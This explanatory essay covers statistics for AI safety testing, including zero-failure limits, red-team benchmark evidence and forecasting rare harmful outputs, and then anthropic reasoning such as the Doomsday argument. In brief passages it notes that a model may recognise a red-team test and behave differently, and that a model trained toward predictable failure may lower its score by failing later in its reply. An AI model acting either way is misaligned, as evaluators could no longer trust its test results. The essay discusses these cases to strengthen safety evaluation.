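The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Any rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to check reports of operations with no complications when the sample has more than 30 patients.

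After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At one million conversations a day, the tests don't rule out 1,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower.

Ruling out rare failures requires very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million trials with no failures. If the true rate is one in 10 million and she runs only one million trials, she has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, since (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90. At one million uses a day, her customers would encounter a failure about once every ten days.

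A few failures leave almost as much uncertainty as none. The upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. One failure in 3,000 tests is therefore compatible with anywhere from 17 to 1,600 failures a day, using the 95% lower and upper limits.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

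Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the common mistake of treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in a future sample. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the next 3,000 tests will produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

### Choosing a prior for zero failures

Finding the probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% requires a prior, so the rule of three can't give it. A beta prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier trials, as it did when the company pooled its payment runs with its other agent runs. If the prior is equivalent to *a* failures in *m* trials, the average estimate of the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is *a*/(*m* + *n*).

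A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, and is equivalent to adding one failure in two trials to the sample. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and is equivalent to adding half a failure in one trial.

A developer can also base the prior on her earlier models. Suppose her last three models failed about 0.05% of the time, with a spread that makes their record equivalent to one failure in 2,000 trials. Suppose also that all ten models she has released averaged 0.2% and varied more, which makes their record equivalent to two failures in 1,000 trials. The table shows how many failures per million conversations each prior implies after 3,000 tests without a failure.

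| Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 333 | 1,000 |
| Jeffreys | 167 | 640 |
| Last three models | 200 | 600 |
| All ten models | 500 | 1,190 |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three, but according to Tuyl and colleagues, most other default priors don't. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this kind of disagreement is a reason to use a prior based on real information. But the developer then has to decide which earlier models the new one resembles, which is the reference-class problem again. If she trained it like the last three, 200 is the better estimate. If she changed the training method, she has less reason to leave out the other seven.

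More clean tests won't settle this. When n is large, the average estimate is close to a/n, so it stays proportional to a, the number of imaginary failures. After 300,000 clean tests, the two priors from earlier models give 3.3 and 6.6 failures per million, both much lower than before, but the second is still twice the first.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as the estimate, which may seem a safer way to avoid the choice, can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose the developer's current model failed 9 times in 30,000 tests, or 0.03%, and its replacement passed 3,000 tests without a failure. If she uses the replacement's upper limit of 0.1% as its failure rate, she will keep the current model. But under the prior from the last three models, the replacement's average estimate is 0.02%, so she has probably kept the worse model.

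*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that summing several limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of failure, using a separate set of 3,000 prompts for each, and finds none. The ten limits add up to 1%, but with uniform priors the 95% limit on the total is about 0.52%, because the ten rates are unlikely to all be near their limits.

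### What a clean red-team test can prove

In July 2026, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs worked out what clean results can establish in red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers someone undecided between two failure rates, a higher one p and a lower one half as large. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

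[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a run with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, so even odds become about 14 to 1 against it. If p is 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so even odds become only 1.3 to 1 against it.

How far the odds need to move depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the result has to cut them by a factor of 100. The next table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for this standard and for weaker ones.

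| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Miss a rate of p less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, then for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run with no failures can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. Help with chemical or biological weapons might be that rare, but its real rate is largely unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

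Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them, saying that a clean run on AdvBench can support a tenfold shift "toward safety" when harm is common. But the shift is toward safety only if the lower failure rate is safe. Here the shift is from 1% towards 0.5%, and a 0.5% rate would mean 5,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million conversations a day.

Kaur finds that when p is above about 0.13%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. But Kaur also notes that above about 0.27%, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more failures. At 1%, for example, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean run favours it more strongly.

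### Comparing two models

Detecting an improvement from one model to the next takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites, meaning the chance that a comparison would detect a real fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 14.9% for the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for the largest, SafetyBench (2,100 questions). Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. If the rate fell from 8% to 4%, half the suites would have enough power.

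These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, not on the prompts' quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

### Skilled attackers and known-unsafe models

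Skilled red-teamers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to match this when the higher failure rate is 0.1%.

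Even when a team breaks most unsafe models, how much its failures show depends on how often it also breaks acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together lower the odds that a model is unsafe less than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. A developer therefore has to try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous capabilities but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. If the new model recognises the test and the known-unsafe model doesn't, the failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

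### How closely benchmarks resemble real chats

All these calculations concern the population the prompts came from. Kaur tested how closely benchmark prompts resemble real use by comparing those in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. On a neural network's measure of similarity in meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. Benchmark prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled real chats.

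Part of this gap is unavoidable, because prompts about one subject will resemble each other more than they resemble chats about everything. But the result shows that a benchmark run without failures is poor evidence about ordinary use unless there is reason to think that failures on the two are related.

Kaur says explicitly that this doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, and a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

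### Making rare failures more common

Researchers can measure a failure too rare for ordinary testing by making it more common on purpose, then correcting for the change with importance weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this method to a model's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. The paper tests several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74.0% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

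To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the alteration makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely. In 500 samples, the altered model will give about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

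In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The researchers tested it on fairly small models and single questions, without extended reasoning or tools.

The method also starts from a given list of requests, so it can't find rare requests that are missing from the list, only rare answers to those on it. The researchers used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests, with good results. But the requests were all rewordings of 309 originals, with 25 rewordings of each, and the researchers split them at random, using 30% to make the prediction and 70% to check it. Nearly every request in the second group would have had another rewording of the same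 original in the first, whereas new users will ask about things that no such list covers.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close each test came to failing and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A test set with no failures may still contain some queries with a chance of one in a million and others with a chance of one in 10,000. The forecast takes four steps.

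1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel type, for which the chance of exceeding a high score x is about e^(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of that chance, −(x − μ)/β, is a straight line in x.

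On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again gives 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000. Continuing the line gives 1.7% for the top query in 100,000 and 6.5% for the top query in a million, so a developer would have good reason to worry even after 1,000 tests without a failure.

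Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used a much smaller sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of them. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of comparisons, 72% were that close. The average error in the wider set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

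Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the top ten scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate the first assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking further would require generating millions of queries.

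### A later test of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that any prompt would make a model start its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of prompts only about eight times the size of the test sample.

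Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three sources. Random variation in the top scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why they overestimated more often than they underestimated. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The forecast will be too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test sample lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. How the model handles the attacks can't be predicted by fitting a line to the other prompts' scores.

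Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. On new sets of toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model trained this way may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by failing later in its reply, where the score doesn't capture the failure. A developer who uses this method therefore needs a check that played no part in the training.

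### Misleading zeros

The simplest misuse is to report "no failures found" without the number of trials. After 30 trials without a failure, the limit is about 10%, and after 30,000 it is 0.01%. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Giving only a percentage doesn't solve this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures, because developers round their figures. Four failures in 1,000 could be reported as 0%.

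A larger n can also mislead if it counts repeated attempts as independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* finds that, among published zero and near-zero results, an OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 20 hacking challenges, treating them as 600 independent trials puts the upper limit on its success rate at 0.5%. But if the attempts at a challenge always turn out alike, there are only 20 independent trials, and the limit is 14%.

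Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 3,000 prompts made from 120 templates, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it matters, because this formula is approximate.

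Sampling several answers to each prompt can also make the failure rate unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one harmful answer. The share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of those four prompts produced only one, to 1.2%, if all five answers to each were harmful.

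The most serious mistake is to quote a limit on the failure rate in tests as a limit on the failure rate in use. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 0.1% limit applies only to cases drawn the way the tests were. If 0.5% of customers' requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. A deployment simulation with 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and no failures would support the 0.1% limit much better, though only for the users and weeks it sampled, and only if the model behaves in the replay as it does in the live product.

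## Inferring from one's own existence: self-sampling, self-indication and mediocrity

Philosophers and physicists call it anthropic reasoning when someone infers what the world is like from her own existence. She has a sample of one, herself, and knows of no process that selected her. A developer who has run 3,000 tests, by contrast, can ask who wrote the prompts and which kinds of request the prompts left out.

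In 1974 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that we can observe only what is compatible with our existence as observers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, compares this to a telephone poll, which can't tell us the opinions of people without telephones. Few people dispute Carter's point, but it is more controversial to treat oneself as typical of some class of observers and infer from that how many observers there are.

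The step looks harmless in an example of his own that the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls in *Observation Selection Theory* (Bostrom, 2002). A dungeon has 100 cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the prisoners know this but can't see their own cell's colour. Each should presumably be 90% confident that her cell is blue, and if they all guess blue, 90 of them will be right. Each prisoner's belief is self-locating, meaning that it is about which of several cases in the world she is. The prisoners already know what the dungeon is like. The difficulties begin when a person uses facts about who she is as evidence about what the world is like.

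### The assumptions as likelihoods

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in one's reference class. It supplies the likelihood that Bayes' theorem needs. If hypothesis H is true, let C be the number of observers in the class and D the number of them who have the same evidence E as the reasoner. Then

P(E | H) = D / C.

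The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats one's existence as evidence that there are many observers. In its usual form, it multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by C. People who accept SIA normally apply SSA as well, and the two together give H a weight of

P(H) × C × D/C = P(H) × D.

The size of the reference class cancels out, so each hypothesis is weighted by the number of observers who would be in the reasoner's situation if it were true. Below, "SIA" means this combined rule.

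Another of Bostrom's examples shows how the two rules differ. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the one with the black beard. Whoever is created spends an hour in the dark before the lights come on and they can see themselves in a mirror. The table gives the probability that someone in this world should assign to heads.

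| | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, finding oneself in the dark is certain either way, so it is no evidence about the coin. Seeing a black beard then favours tails, because everyone has one on tails but only half the people do on heads. Under SIA, existing favours heads by two to one, and seeing the black beard cancels this. SSA therefore departs from the coin's known chance of one half after the beard is seen, while SIA departs from it before. Most of the famous puzzles in the field are versions of one of these two departures.

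A person can also be unsure what time it is. Bostrom therefore proposed a strong self-sampling assumption, which replaces observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. Suppose a man with no lasting memory spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment he should be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room, because it contains two thirds of his observer-moments.

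In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty on Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday if a fair coin lands tails. A drug makes her forget the Monday awakening. The self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. The self-sampling assumption gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only her awakenings in the experiment.

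Cosmologists use a close relative of SSA called the principle of mediocrity, which assumes that one's own case is typical of its class unless evidence suggests otherwise. They need something like it to test theories with many universes that have different physical constants. If every value occurs somewhere, the fact that someone measured a particular value can't be evidence against the theory. Under mediocrity, the likelihood of our measurement is the share of observers in the class who get that result, which is again D/C.

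### The Doomsday argument

The best-known use of SSA is an argument about the future of humanity. Carter thought of it first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. According to *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002), the argument's supporters have included Hájek and several physicists.

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Based on ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, someone gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. She also knows her birth rank, her place in the order of all human births, which Bostrom puts at about 60 billion.

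If her reference class is all humans, then under SSA her chance of having that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct, and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total, which raises the odds on that total from 5:95 to 5,000:95, or a probability of 98%.

SIA exactly cancels this effect. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so under SIA her existence lowers the odds on the smaller total to 5 to 95,000. Her birth rank then multiplies those odds by 1,000, returning them to 5 to 95, a probability of 5%.

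The 98% also depends on who belongs to the reference class. In the larger world, most people live far in the future, and by then our descendants might have three arms or computers in their brains. Suppose only 400 billion of the 200 trillion are similar enough to us to count. The birth rank is then twice as probable under the smaller total, the odds become 10 to 95, and the probability falls to 9.5%.

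| Members of the class in the larger world | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|
| All 200 trillion | 98% |
| 2 trillion | 34% |
| 400 billion | 9.5% |
| 200 billion | 5% |

The prior, the birth rank and the two possible totals are the same in every row, so the choice of class alone determines whether doom is nearly certain or unlikely.

Neal considers this the argument's biggest problem. Whether people with implants count as human is closer to an ethical question than a factual one, and he finds it absurd that the answer should change anyone's estimate of the chance that our descendants will colonise the galaxy. Discoveries about the past cause a similar problem. If archaeologists found that an extra 100 billion people had once lived in China, everyone's birth rank would rise, and in Neal's example the odds of colonising the galaxy would double.

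Leslie thought that any class would do if one adjusts the prior to suit it. Bostrom gives a counterexample. Suppose someone is convinced that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and she puts the chance of extinction before 2100 at 25%. She can apply the doomsday argument to all humans or only to the people who know about Crick and Watson. Her prior is the same in both cases because the event is the same, but the two classes give different answers. She could make the answers agree by choosing a different prior for each class, but those priors would no longer represent what she believed beforehand.

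Some common objections to the doomsday argument are mistaken. Whether it predicts doom still depends on other evidence, because the argument only multiplies the prior odds. Someone who started with a one in a million chance of the smaller total number of humans would end up at about 0.1%. The argument would have misled a Cro-Magnon, but that doesn't refute it, because any probabilistic method will mislead in unusual cases. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that if every human guesses that she is not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them will be right. A single observation can also be strong evidence. If an urn is equally likely to contain ten numbered balls or a million, and a random draw produces ball number 7, the probability that it contains ten is 99.999%.

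The urn is a good guide to the Doomsday argument only if being born is like being drawn from an urn. Whoever drew the ball could have drawn any of the others, but nobody drew the 60-billionth human from a list of everyone who will ever live.

### When other observers are left out

SSA can give a different answer if the reference class includes beings on other planets. Suppose someone knows there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, but doesn't know which kind humanity is. She again starts with a 5% chance that humanity is the small kind.

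Before considering her birth rank, she should take into account that most people live in large civilisations. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to be human if humanity is large, so the odds on "small" fall by a factor of 1,000. Learning that she is among the first 200 billion people in her species raises those odds by the same factor, which returns her probability for "small" to 5% and removes the Doomsday effect without using SIA.

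Bostrom concludes that nobody should apply SSA while ignoring outsiders, meaning observers who belong in the reference class but play no part in the calculation. Merely suspecting that aliens exist doesn't cancel the effect, however. If nobody knows what share of civilisations stay small, our early birth rank is evidence under SSA that most do, and therefore that ours probably will.

The same requirement explains why a 30-year-old woman shouldn't use the argument to conclude that she will die soon. Other people are the outsiders in her case, and she knows roughly how long they live.

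### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simpler version in 1993 that uses no prior at all. He assumed that if there is nothing special about the time of an observation, it falls at a random point in the life of the thing observed. There is then a 95% chance that it falls between 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through. At 2.5%, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at 97.5% it is one thirty-ninth as long. So with 95% confidence,

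past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His formula gives it a remaining life of between about ten weeks and 312 years, and it fell 20 years later. He accepted that the formula doesn't work at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

The interval from Gott's formula depends on the unit and class the user chooses before applying it. For humanity, the user can count births or years. Sixty billion past births give between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future ones. With a steady population of 12 billion and lives of 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, so humanity would last between 10 and about 15,600 more years. If we instead count years and take the species to be 200,000 years old, the interval runs from about 5,100 years to 7.8 million. Both limits are about 500 times as high as when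 counting births. Bostrom explains that the reason for counting births is that a growing population puts most people late in the history so far.

Gott's method also leaves out everything else the observer knows. Bostrom imagines a member of a terrorist group that plans to blow up Stonehenge and has already loaded the explosives into its truck. This person should obviously not use Stonehenge's age to estimate how long it will last.

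Even with no such knowledge, finding the thing still there is evidence that it lasts a long time. Suppose a traveller's visit could have fallen in any year of a particular century, and a wall built in that century will stand for either 10 years or 40. She is four times as likely to find it standing if it lasts 40 years. But a wall she finds standing is four times as likely to be in its eighth year if it lasts only 10. Gott counted only the second effect, but the two cancel, so finding the wall in its eighth year doesn't change her odds between 10 and 40 years.

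Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, shows how little Gott's interval establishes. If our place in history is random, there is also only a 5% chance that it lies in the 5% nearest the middle. Taking 109 billion as the number of people born so far, Lacki concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or many trillions. This interval is as valid as Gott's and rests on the same assumption, so the pessimism in Gott's comes from which 5% he left out. Lacki notes that this objection does not work against the Bayesian argument, which does assign a low probability to a long future.

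### A class that changes with the observer-moment

Bostrom accepts SSA's general approach but wants to avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion. He suggests that a person's reference class may depend on her current observer-moment. In the case of the bearded people, everyone in the dark is in much the same position, so their observer-moments form one class. Once the lights come on, someone who knows that he has a black beard is in a relevantly different state, and his class contains only observer-moments in which the observer knows he has a black beard.

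Every member of that new class sees a black beard whether the coin landed heads or tails. The likelihood is therefore 1 in both cases, and the probability of heads stays at one half, as it was in the dark. Bostrom avoids both departures in the table, and the same treatment removes the Doomsday effect.

This looks like a violation of Bayes' theorem, since a person in the dark already thinks that a black beard would favour tails by two to one. Bostrom answers that the person also loses information when the lights come on, because he can no longer truly say that he is currently ignorant of his beard's colour. Simple updating applies only when a person gains information and loses none. Bostrom claims only that a person may change reference class here, not that he must.

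The smallest possible class contains only the observer-moments that the reasoner can't tell apart from her own. This class is precise and requires no personal judgment, but Bostrom shows that always using it would make much of cosmology impossible. In a big enough universe, some observers, whom Bostrom calls freak observers, will get almost any result, either through faulty equipment or because they are brains with false memories that formed by chance out of a gas cloud.

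Suppose that on one theory, 999 in 1,000 observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and on another only 1 in 1,000 do, with the rest measuring 3.1. We measure 2.7. If the reference class includes all these observers, our result favours the first theory by 999 to 1. But if we use the smallest class, everyone in it has measured 2.7 on either theory, so our result doesn't favour either one.

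Bostrom concludes that the right class is wider than the smallest one. But his solution for the bearded people uses a class that seems too small by the same test. Suppose three people are in separate rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the other, one has a black beard and two have white beards. A man who sees that he has a black beard should favour the first theory by two to one, as Bostrom agrees. He can't reach that conclusion if his class contains only people who know that they have black beards. The man therefore needs the narrow class when the number of people depends on the theory and a wider one when it doesn't, although his situation is almost the same in both cases.

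The best defence is that choosing a reference class resembles choosing a prior. Bostrom suspects that reasonable people may differ over the class, within limits, as they do over priors. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a choice of class doesn't. The comparison is fair in one respect, since ordinary evidence about humanity's prospects will eventually outweigh a badly chosen class, as it does a bad prior. But even if Bostrom is right, his theory provides no basis for someone undecided between 98% and 9.5% to choose between them.

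### Doing without a class

Neal proposes abandoning reference classes. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, a person conditions on everything she knows, including all her memories, except the fact that the memories are hers. Her evidence is just that someone with exactly these memories exists.

His example is an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times. One of them gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on the fact that somebody got that sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9%. This can't be right, because she had to get some sequence, and which one should make no difference.

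Now she also considers everything else she remembers, such as her school and her taste in music. The chance that any given subject has all these characteristics is some tiny number ε. With n subjects, the chance that at least one does is very close to nε. The probability of n subjects is therefore proportional to n, so it is 20/210 (9.5%) for 20 subjects and 1/210 (0.5%) for one. She would get the same figures by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit her.

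The method gives the same answers as SIA whenever nε is small. It also removes the Doomsday effect directly. The chance that someone exists with a birth rank of 60 billion and a particular set of memories is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people ever live, since both totals include a person with that rank.

Neal tests such results by asking whether a companion with the same information would agree. Suppose a sailor tosses a coin before visiting two ports, with a woman in each. On tails he has one child with each woman. On heads he has only one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook. A daughter of his who has never seen the guidebook wonders how the coin landed. Her mother was certain to have a child with him on tails and had a one in two chance on heads, so the mother should give heads a probability of 1/3. If the daughter uses SSA with the sailor's children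 as her reference class, she will say 1/2. They have the same information, and the mother's reasoning doesn't raise the question of who she might have been.

If the daughter then finds that her port comes first in the guidebook, her mother will move to 1/2, because the daughter would have been born either way. Under SSA, the daughter will move to 2/3.

The case is ordinary, with no memory loss or machines that create people, so the disagreement between mother and daughter counts heavily against using SSA with such a narrow reference class.

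Neal's method is also limited, because in a large enough universe someone with exactly the observer's memories almost certainly exists whichever theory is true. That person's existence is then no longer evidence for any of the theories, and the problem of freak observers returns. Neal mostly restricts the method to smaller universes, which he argues can still be vast. He also argues that thought experiments pushed to extremes have produced false paradoxes before.

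### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA doesn't depend on the choice of reference class, but it favours theories with more observers, and Bostrom illustrates the problem with a story. Physicists have narrowed the fundamental theories down to two. In the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and in the second, a trillion times as many. The evidence favours neither, and a cheap experiment will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as probable as the first. If one theory posits infinitely many observers and the other finitely many, SIA makes the infinite one certain.

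Neal divides the story into two versions. If the theories agree about the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers occur, he thinks the philosopher is right. If every star had a watcher who would exist whichever theory is true, the watcher beside our sun would see that intelligent life has appeared here, which is far more probable if such life is common. She should favour the theory with more observers, and so should we, because we have the same information. If the theories differ in the size of the universe, the larger universe would also contain more watchers, and Neal thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion.

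SSA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions in other cases. Suppose two theories agree about Earth, but one adds a trillion times as many observers elsewhere, all of whom can tell that they are not on Earth. SIA leaves the relative probabilities of the theories unchanged, because both contain the same number of observers in our situation. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, shifts the odds towards the theory with fewer observers by a factor of about a trillion. The philosopher's overconfidence is therefore a poor reason to choose SSA over SIA, though it may be a good reason to doubt both.

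### Typicality in cosmology

In 2007 the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki challenged the assumption that we are typical. Friederich (2017) describes their example in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*. One theory implies that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, while another implies that there are only humans. If there are 1,000 Jovians for every human, we are highly untypical on the first theory. Assuming typicality therefore counts against that theory by about 1,000 to 1, which would nearly rule out intelligent life on Jupiter without any observation of the planet.

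Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin replied in 2008 that SIA cancels this preference. The theory with Jovians has about 1,000 times as many observers, so SIA raises its prior by the same factor. They acknowledged that this leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. They also proposed limiting the reference class to observers with the same information as ourselves, which would exclude Jovians because they presumably know that they aren't human.

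In defence of typicality, Lacki notes that Jupiter does seem to be uninhabited, although astronomers in past centuries expected other planets to have life. He thinks the real objection is that the same reasoning counts against intelligent life everywhere else in the universe.

Friederich considers Garriga and Vilenkin's class too narrow. Each prisoner in the dungeon can rationally give every cell the same probability, even though the prisoners have different memories. He proposes that the class contain exactly those observers one could be, given one's background information. A prisoner who doesn't know her cell number could be any of the 100, so all of them belong. We know that we are human, so the Jovians don't belong, and the reasoning no longer favors the hypothesis that Jupiter is lifeless.

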